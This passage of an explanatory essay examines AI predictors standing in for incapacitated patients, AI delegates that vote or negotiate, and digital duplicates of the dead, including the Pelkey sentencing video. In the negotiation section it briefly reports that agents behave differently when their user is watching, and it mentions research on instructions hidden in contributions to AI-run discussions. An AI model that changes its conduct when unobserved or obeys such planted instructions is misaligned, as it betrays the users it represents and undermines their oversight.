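Howard and colleagues contrast these interviews with earlier research in which most patients preferred more accurate predictions to methods that would spare their relatives stress. They recommend that patients and surrogates discuss beforehand how the surrogate will decide, including whether to use a predictor. If patient and surrogate can't agree, the patient can consider naming a different surrogate.

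### Would a prediction make the decision easier to bear?

In a 2011 systematic review, Rid and Wendler found that making treatment decisions causes emotional strain for at least a third of surrogates, and that worry about whether they had made the right decision added significantly to the distress. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of intensive care patients' relatives developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Among relatives who made end-of-life decisions, the share was nearly 82%.

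Most of these relatives were also losing someone they loved, so the decision can't explain the whole difference. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of intensive care surrogates, suggests more cautiously that making the decision may be part of the cause.

There is good reason to expect a prediction to help surrogates. Those who felt sure of the patient's wishes often described their role as passing those wishes on, and one said she had "basically no regrets" because she had done what the patient wanted. In another study, surrogates felt less stress when the patient had left an advance directive. One of Howard and colleagues' interviewees thought a predictor built from other people's answers might make a surrogate feel less alone.

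A prediction could also make things worse for surrogates. Rid and Wendler note that surrogates would learn how likely the prediction is to be wrong, and that some may take it as a challenge to their judgment or feel that it ignores what was individual about the patient. If S's parents keep the tube in despite an 80% chance that she would refuse it, and she lives for years without awareness, they may be haunted by that number. Lindemann and Nelson would add that the prediction encourages surrogates to judge themselves by the wrong standard.

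The effect probably depends on how sure the surrogate was beforehand. A prediction of 95% may relieve a husband who has no idea what his wife would want, but one of 55% would hardly help him. A husband who is sure but mistaken may suffer more when he sees the prediction, even if it leads to the treatment his wife would have chosen. Howard and colleagues describe this as an ethical dilemma that hospitals should address before they use a predictor.

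A predictor meant to help families might not help them, and could even harm them. In a trial with families of chronically critically ill patients, meetings led by palliative care staff did not reduce the families' anxiety or depression and may have increased their symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Rid and Wendler recognized in 2014 that a predictor might not help surrogates, and called for a controlled trial that would also compare the effects of using it as a discussion aid, a weak default and a strong default.

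### When the surrogate and the model disagree

Suppose a surrogate is right 68% of the time, the average in the 2006 review, and a model is right 70.6% of the time, the Swiss model's best score. These figures come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. Suppose also that patients are equally likely to accept or refuse, that each predictor is as accurate for patients who would accept as for those who would refuse, and that the two predictors' errors are independent.

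Both are right 0.68 × 0.706 = 48.0% of the time and both are wrong 0.32 × 0.294 = 9.4% of the time, so they agree in 57.4% of cases. When they agree, they are right 48.0 / 57.4 = 84% of the time.

The model and the surrogate disagree in the other 42.6% of cases. The model alone is right in 22.6% of all cases (0.32 × 0.706), and the surrogate alone is right in 20.0% (0.68 × 0.294). So when they disagree, the model is right only 53% of the time.

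If a hospital always followed the model, it would overrule about 43 families in every 100, but only 2.6 more patients would get the treatment they would have chosen, or about one for every 16 families overruled.

The errors probably aren't independent. Relatives and models both rely on what most people want, so both tend to be wrong about unusual patients, and the model may depend on information that the relatives supplied. The next table shows the effect of correlated errors, where 0 means the errors are independent:

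| Correlation between errors | How often they disagree | Accuracy when they agree | Model's accuracy when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 84% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 78% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 75% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 11% | 72% | 62% |

The more the model and the surrogate tend to be wrong in the same cases, the less often they disagree and the more likely the model is to be right when they do. The overall gain from following the model stays at 2.6 points, the difference between their accuracies. Their agreement also becomes weaker evidence that they are right. A surrogate who has already seen the prediction may repeat it, so doctors should ask for the surrogate's view first.

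A much better model, one that was right 85% of the time, would be right in 73% of its disagreements with surrogates if its errors were independent of theirs. The hospital would then overrule about two families for each extra patient who got the right treatment. Hubbard and Greenblum's proposal needs a model closer to this one than to any that researchers have so far compared with relatives.

Averages also matter less than how confident the model is about a particular patient. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 95% chance that a patient would refuse a treatment, but her surrogate, who is right 68% of the time, says she would accept it. Multiplying the model's odds of 19 to 1 by 0.32 / 0.68 leaves about 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of refusal. If the model had given only 60%, the same calculation would leave 41%, and the surrogate would probably be right. The surrogate's answer becomes the more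 likely one when the model's probability falls below the surrogate's accuracy. A husband who clearly remembers his wife discussing the treatment may be right far more than 68% of the time, and only an extremely confident prediction should outweigh him.

The decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. The earlier example counted an unwanted death as nine times as bad as an unwanted treatment, so stopping treatment required a 90% chance that the patient would refuse it. Even when the model and the surrogate agree on refusal, that chance is only 84%. By the same rule, doctors should overrule a family that wants to stop whenever the model predicts more than about a 19% chance that the patient would want to continue. Few people would accept that, so either the nine-to-one ratio is too high for patients like S, or families have some authority that doesn't depend on accuracy.

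A hospital could also misuse an unbiased model by running it selectively. If the hospital ran the model in the first example only when families asked for treatment, and always followed it, it would stop treatment for about 21 patients in every 100. About 10 of those 21 would have wanted to continue, and no patient would receive treatment that their family had refused. To avoid this, the hospital should decide in advance which kinds of cases call for a prediction, regardless of what the family wants.

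### A contented patient and her earlier self

Unlike S, who has no awareness, many patients who lack capacity have present wishes that could conflict with a prediction. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still well, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. She then gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

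Dworkin thinks treating Margo would violate her autonomy, though he allows that there might be other reasons to treat her. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but he argues that her earlier convictions about it still matter, and that respecting her autonomy means following the decision she based on them.

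The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people don't care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives an overall shape. People who sign such directives may also know little about life with dementia, and they can't revise their instructions once they learn what it is like. Margo now has an interest in continuing a life she enjoys, and Dresser would not let her die for the sake of concerns she no longer has.

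The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that some people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, in the sense of thinking them worth caring about, even if they need help to act on their values. A woman who is proud of helping the other residents, for example, thinks helping them is worthwhile, which is more than wanting company. On Jaworska's view, the choice is therefore not always between past convictions and present pleasures, and respect for autonomy can require doctors to follow what such a patient values now. Her argument doesn't apply to a patient who can still enjoy things but no longer values anything in that sense.

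A perfectly accurate predictor would not settle this disagreement. A P4 trained on Margo's old letters might correctly predict that her earlier self would refuse antibiotics, and Dresser would still object to withholding them. Even Dworkin's argument supports following a prediction less strongly than following a directive, because it relies partly on a decision Margo made. If she had signed nothing, a model could provide evidence of her critical interests but not of any decision to put them ahead of her later happiness.

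Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) write in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* that people misjudge how well they would adapt to illness. Someone's earlier statements can therefore be poor evidence of how they feel now, even when they are good evidence of what that person would have chosen.

Earp and colleagues agree that doctors should ask incapacitated patients about their present attitudes if the patients can express them. They reason that the answers may be clues to what the patient wanted before, or may deserve consideration in their own right. These two reasons can lead to different decisions. Margo's happiness may be weak evidence of what she would once have chosen, but still a strong reason to treat her pneumonia.

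A patient who can't make medical decisions may still be able to choose a surrogate to make them. Navin, Wasserman and colleagues argue in *Who should get to choose their surrogates?* (2021) that these are distinct abilities, and that health care teams should check whether a patient can choose a surrogate. A woman with dementia might be unable to compare two operations but still know which of her daughters she trusts. They would give her as much say over her surrogate as a patient with full capacity. Her present choice should prevail even if a model predicts that she would once have chosen another daughter.

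### Conditions for deferring to a prediction

Someone who cares only about giving patients the treatment they would have chosen should follow the model when the probability it assigns to its prediction is higher than the surrogate's likely accuracy in that case, after adjusting for how harmful each possible mistake would be. This requires evidence that the model is calibrated for similar patients. Better evidence from the family, such as a clear memory of what the patient said, would raise the surrogate's likely accuracy and could reverse the decision.

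Lindemann and Nelson hold that a surrogate who has considered the prediction may decide against it, though their view leaves doctors room to step in if the surrogate is plainly self-serving. For Kim, the answer would depend on what the patient entrusted to the surrogate. A good prediction could correct a wife whose husband asked her only to report his wishes, but if he asked her to use her own judgment, her decision should stand even when the prediction is probably right about what he would have chosen.

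Dresser's argument implies that the prediction should give way whenever following it would seriously harm a patient who is content now, and Jaworska's implies that it should give way when it conflicts with what the patient still values. Dworkin gives more weight to the earlier self, but his argument would support following a prediction only if there were strong evidence that it reflected the patient's deep convictions.

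None of these views gives doctors a general right to use a prediction to overrule a family. Doctors have the strongest reason to rely on one when a patient has no relatives or friends, the medical answer is unclear, and the doctors can't discover what the patient wanted. Even then, the 33.9% of surveyed patients who wanted their doctors to decide were asking for a doctor's judgment, and a doctor could judge the prediction wrong.

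Nobody has tested a model on patients like S, and she never said whose judgment she trusted most, so a prediction about her should serve only as an aid to discussion. Her doctors could ask her husband and her parents to write down what they think she would choose, and why, before any of them sees the prediction. If the law lets her husband decide, he could still go against an 80% prediction, but he should explain his reasons to her parents.

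## What changes when the proxy acts for someone who is healthy, or dead?

A proxy acting for a healthy person can ask what that person wants, which S's doctors cannot do. Suppose that two years before her cardiac arrest, S had let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, book her train tickets. The agent could have asked her whenever it was unsure what she wanted, but if it had asked about everything, it would have saved her no work.

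### When should a proxy ask?

A simple rule is that a proxy should ask when the chance of an error *p*, multiplied by the cost of the error *L*, exceeds the cost of interrupting the person *c*:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that S would take the cheap early train. The ticket is non-refundable, a wrong choice would cost her $40, and a question costs her about $2 in time and attention. The expected loss from not asking is 0.1 × $40 = $4, so the agent should ask. If she could exchange the ticket for a $10 fee, the expected loss would be $1, and the agent should buy it without asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats such decisions as a case of an older problem in decision theory, whether information is worth what it costs.

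The rule assumes that S's answer would be right. If her hurried replies were wrong 4% of the time, asking her would save only (0.10 − 0.04) × $40 = $2.40, which barely justifies the interruption.

The rule also works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated. If the agent is 97% confident in cases where it is right only 90% of the time, it will calculate an expected loss of $1.20 and buy the ticket without asking. S would notice an underconfident agent because it would ask her too often, but she might not notice overconfidence until the agent had made many mistakes. Developers could have the agent occasionally ask even when it is confident, to check whether its confidence is justified.

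An agent can also look for the answer before it asks, for instance in S's old bookings. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how long an agent should keep looking when it can't proceed without the missing information. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than

*q* × (*η* + *w*/*a*)

Here *q* is the chance that the search succeeds, *η* is the cost of asking, 1/*a* is the expected wait for a reply and *w* is the cost of each period of waiting. If asking costs $2, S usually takes two hours to reply and waiting costs $1.50 an hour, a successful search saves $5. A search with a 20% chance of success is then worth up to $1. When asking is cheap enough, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

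Small errors can add up even if the agent follows the simple rule. Suppose it makes 50 choices a month for S, each with a 2% chance of a $40 mistake. The expected loss on each choice is $0.80, less than the $2 cost of asking her a question, so the agent never asks, and S loses $40 a month on average. If the mistakes are unrelated, that is still less than the $100 cost of asking about all 50 choices. But if most of them come from a single misunderstanding, such as how much she hates early starts, one question could prevent them. When deciding whether to ask, the agent should therefore count the benefit to every later decision that the answer would improve.

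Errors matter more when the choices are steps in one task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, the agent has only a 36% chance of completing them all without a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should check such a task, based on the chance that each step is correct. The only loss the model counts is the user's time, but the paper suggests that future versions could require confirmation of high-stakes actions however accurate the system seems. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) instead limits how many questions an agent may ask and penalizes demanding or poorly justified questions more heavily. A fixed limit encourages the agent to save its questions for important decisions, but the agent could run out on a day with many of them.

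Some decisions, such as whether to have an operation, require a question whatever the calculation gives.

### Delegates that vote

An AI delegate might be useful for voting, since few people have time to study every policy proposal. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation.

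Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a thesis that includes the study, reports that the four best models were right 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, and in those cases the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

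These models are closer to a PPP than to a personal delegate, because they had no data on the earlier choices of the people whose judgments they predicted. They may also have learned which of the 67 proposals were popular with nearly everyone, so comparing them with the modal baseline would be a harder test.

A person's past votes should help a model predict how they would vote on new questions. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes language models that would vote on shareholders' behalf, cites a 2023 study by Small and colleagues in which models were given people's earlier votes on policy statements. The models' predictions of votes on new statements were accurate and well calibrated, so a model voting for someone might be able to use its confidence in each prediction to decide when to ask them.

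*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compares predicted votes with the votes that individual Americans reported, but leaves out people who voted for a third party or didn't vote. A real delegate would have to identify those people too, because casting a vote on behalf of someone who wouldn't have voted is also a mistake.

Delegates that predict some groups better than others could change the result of a vote. In the Brazilian study, all six models predicted left-wing volunteers better than conservatives or centrists. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a proposal, and the delegates vote correctly for 65% of the supporters and 85% of the opponents. They will cast 45 votes in favour, 39 correct and 6 mistaken, so the proposal will fail 45 to 55, even though 73% of the delegates voted correctly.

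A healthy person can also decide what the delegate should aim for and change the instruction later. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) had language models vote on proposals for people described in short biographies, either following the person's wishes or promoting their long-term interests, and the choice of aim could change the vote. The two aims differ in much the same way as substituted judgment and best interests.

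### Delegates that negotiate

Tests of negotiating agents mostly measure how good a deal the agent gets, not whether its user would have made the same deal. In December 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude interview employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each person's agent $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals for real goods, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal*. To measure how faithfully the agents represented people, researchers could have asked each employee beforehand which offers they would accept, then compared the answers with the deals.

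In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that advised them, coached them or acted for them. The AI's proposals created more total gain for the players than people's own proposals. When it only advised or coached, people often changed or ignored its suggestions and lost much of this benefit. The study found weaker evidence that people who let it act for them earned more themselves.

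In a game with fixed payoffs, overriding a better negotiator is usually a mistake. Outside the laboratory, a person may do it because she cares about something the payoffs leave out. For example, S might sell her bicycle to a student for $60 when a dealer would pay $80. An agent that insisted on the dealer would get her more money, but it would be a worse proxy. In Park and colleagues' money games, simulations likewise made more profitable choices than the people they were meant to imitate.

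*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that a user's involvement changes both the deals an agent reaches and how it represents the user. An agent that S had watched and approved of might therefore behave differently when she left it alone. Strangers can also influence an agent that reads the other side's messages. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis studies attacks in which someone tries to shift a group's conclusion by hiding instructions in a contribution to an AI-run discussion.

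### A dead man's words in court

A dead person can't correct a proxy or experience the effects of its mistakes. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can harm the dead, but a mistaken proxy can clearly harm the living.

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Arizona, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video that used AI to recreate her brother's face and voice. In it, his likeness forgave Horcasitas, in words that Wales had written, as Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*. According to CBS News, she had struggled to write her own statement until she thought about what her brother would say to Horcasitas.

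The script in this case was a relative's guess at what the person would say, like the guesses surrogates make for patients, and not a model's prediction. It was presented with that person's face and voice.

The judge told the court "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, although prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that Horcasitas's lawyer did not object to the video at the hearing but later said it had contributed to a longer sentence. The video's effect is hard to establish, because the judge also heard from Pelkey's relatives and friends, and a plea for forgiveness would more naturally lead to a shorter sentence.

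Opinion was mixed at first. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts, saw no major legal or ethical problem, because a judge, not a jury, watched the video and the family had not submitted it as evidence. The law professor Paul Cassell thought courts should generally allow such statements within reasonable limits, in an essay reposted as Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing*.

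On appeal, the state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and because it was consistent with something he had written, which another relative read in court. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed on 30 September 2026. It upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing, because the judge's reliance on the video had made the first one fundamentally unfair. The court accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video, but wrote that the AI likeness "erases the interpretive distance" between what his family believed he would have said and his own voice. The video disclosed that the likeness was made with AI, but this didn't fix the problem of attributing Wales's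 words to her brother, as Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*.

Wales says she is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing. The judge could then weigh them as a sister's belief about her brother, like any other relative's statement. Neither a better-researched script nor one written by a more accurate model would have removed the court's objection to the video. A proxy for a dead person could avoid that objection by giving a prediction, with a probability and the evidence behind it, instead of speaking in the first person.

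### What the living may change

Courts enforce a will because the person who died made it in a legally valid way, usually by signing it in front of witnesses. So a model's prediction that a man would have left his house to a neighbour doesn't give the neighbour a claim to it.

Even a valid will is not always carried out in full. In most American states, a surviving spouse can claim part of the estate regardless of the will, and French law reserves a share for children. Courts can also refuse to enforce an instruction to destroy property. In 1975, a Missouri appeals court stopped an executor from following a dead woman's instruction to demolish her house, because demolition would have harmed the neighbours and wasted most of the property's value.

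Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, so some outlast their purposes. When a trust's purpose becomes impossible, impracticable or unlawful, a court can replace it with one close to what the founder intended, under a doctrine called cy-près, from the French for "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money for publications and speeches against slavery. Slavery had ended by the time a Massachusetts court considered the trust in 1867, so the court redirected the money to educating formerly enslaved people.

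Cy-près resembles substituted judgment, because the court tries to work out what the founder would have wanted in circumstances he or she didn't foresee. A model trained on Jackson's letters might have provided useful evidence about whether he cared more about schooling or the right to vote. But the court could consider what he would have wanted only because his original purpose could no longer be carried out.

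The Beryl Buck case shows why that restriction matters. When Buck died in 1975, she left a fortune in oil shares to benefit Marin County, a wealthy part of California. The shares turned out to be worth many times more than expected, and the foundation managing the money wanted to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. It argued that she might not have limited her gift to Marin had she known how large it would become. In 1986, a court refused to allow this because the money could still be used as she had asked.

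If a model had given an 80% chance that Buck would have agreed to the change, the foundation would have had stronger evidence for its prediction, but her instruction would still have been workable. If a prediction were enough to change a workable instruction, whoever controlled the model could reopen the trust whenever its terms became inconvenient. This suggests trustees should use a model of a dead founder to help interpret a purpose that is unclear or has failed, but shouldn't give it a vote on the board. Trustees also have to answer to a court for their decisions, which a model cannot do.

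An author's wishes can also conflict with other people's interests. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published *The Trial* instead. Brod already knew Kafka objected, so a model that correctly predicted the objection would not have helped him weigh Kafka's wish against the novel's value to readers. If a model convincingly finished one of Kafka's incomplete novels, readers would still need to know which parts Kafka wrote.

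For a dead parent, the model's role is usually closer to advice. Suppose a daughter asks a model of her father whether to sell the house he left her ten years ago. She owns it, so the decision is hers even if the model correctly predicts that he would have kept it. She should also know whether the model is predicting what he thought when he died or what he would think now, after ten more years of rising repair bills. His record can help with the first prediction, but the second requires guessing how he would have changed.

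### Conditions for a permissible duplicate

In 2024, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed conditions for making and using "digital duplicates", their term for partial recreations of real people that can act at least partly on their own. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* calls the result the "Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle". A duplicate is permissible if it meets all five conditions:

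- The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It produces at least some positive value.
- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
- The situation doesn't require the real person's presence.

The last condition would rule out sending a duplicate to chat with one's spouse every evening. S's booking agent would easily meet the conditions if she had agreed to it, the railway knew it was dealing with a proxy, and her payment details were secure.

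Danaher and Nyholm present these conditions as sufficient, so a duplicate that fails one of them isn't automatically wrong. This matters for the dead, most of whom never consented to being duplicated. Danaher and Nyholm think that anyone making a duplicate should normally get the person's consent before they die, but that a dead person's interest in their likeness probably weakens over time. They compare this to copyright, which often lasts about 70 years after death, and allow for exceptions such as research on public figures.

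The Pelkey video shows a weakness in the third condition. The likeness said that AI had made it, but the judge still responded to the forgiveness as Pelkey's own. People therefore need to know that they are watching a duplicate, and also who chose its words and on what evidence.

Danaher and Nyholm expect the fourth condition to be the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. Tech Policy Press adds that ethical conditions are not enough without enforceable legal rights and secure ways of handling the data. That objection is especially strong for the dead, who can't complain about misuse or withdraw consent. Someone else, such as an executor, would need the legal power to do so for them.

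Daniel Dennett went further and called for a ban on making "counterfeit people", although he had consented to the model that imitated his philosophical writing. He worried that such systems could destroy economies and human freedom, and one person's consent to being copied does not protect everyone else. Nyholm has since worked with Hurshman, Voinea, Earp, Sinnott-Armstrong and many other researchers on *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, which works towards an international consensus.

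None of the five conditions directly requires a duplicate to be accurate, though Danaher and Nyholm count misrepresentation among the harms to reduce. That may be enough for a duplicate that entertains museum visitors. A proxy that spends someone's money or advises the trustees of their charity should also be shown to predict that person's choices better than a simple baseline does, on questions like the ones it will face.
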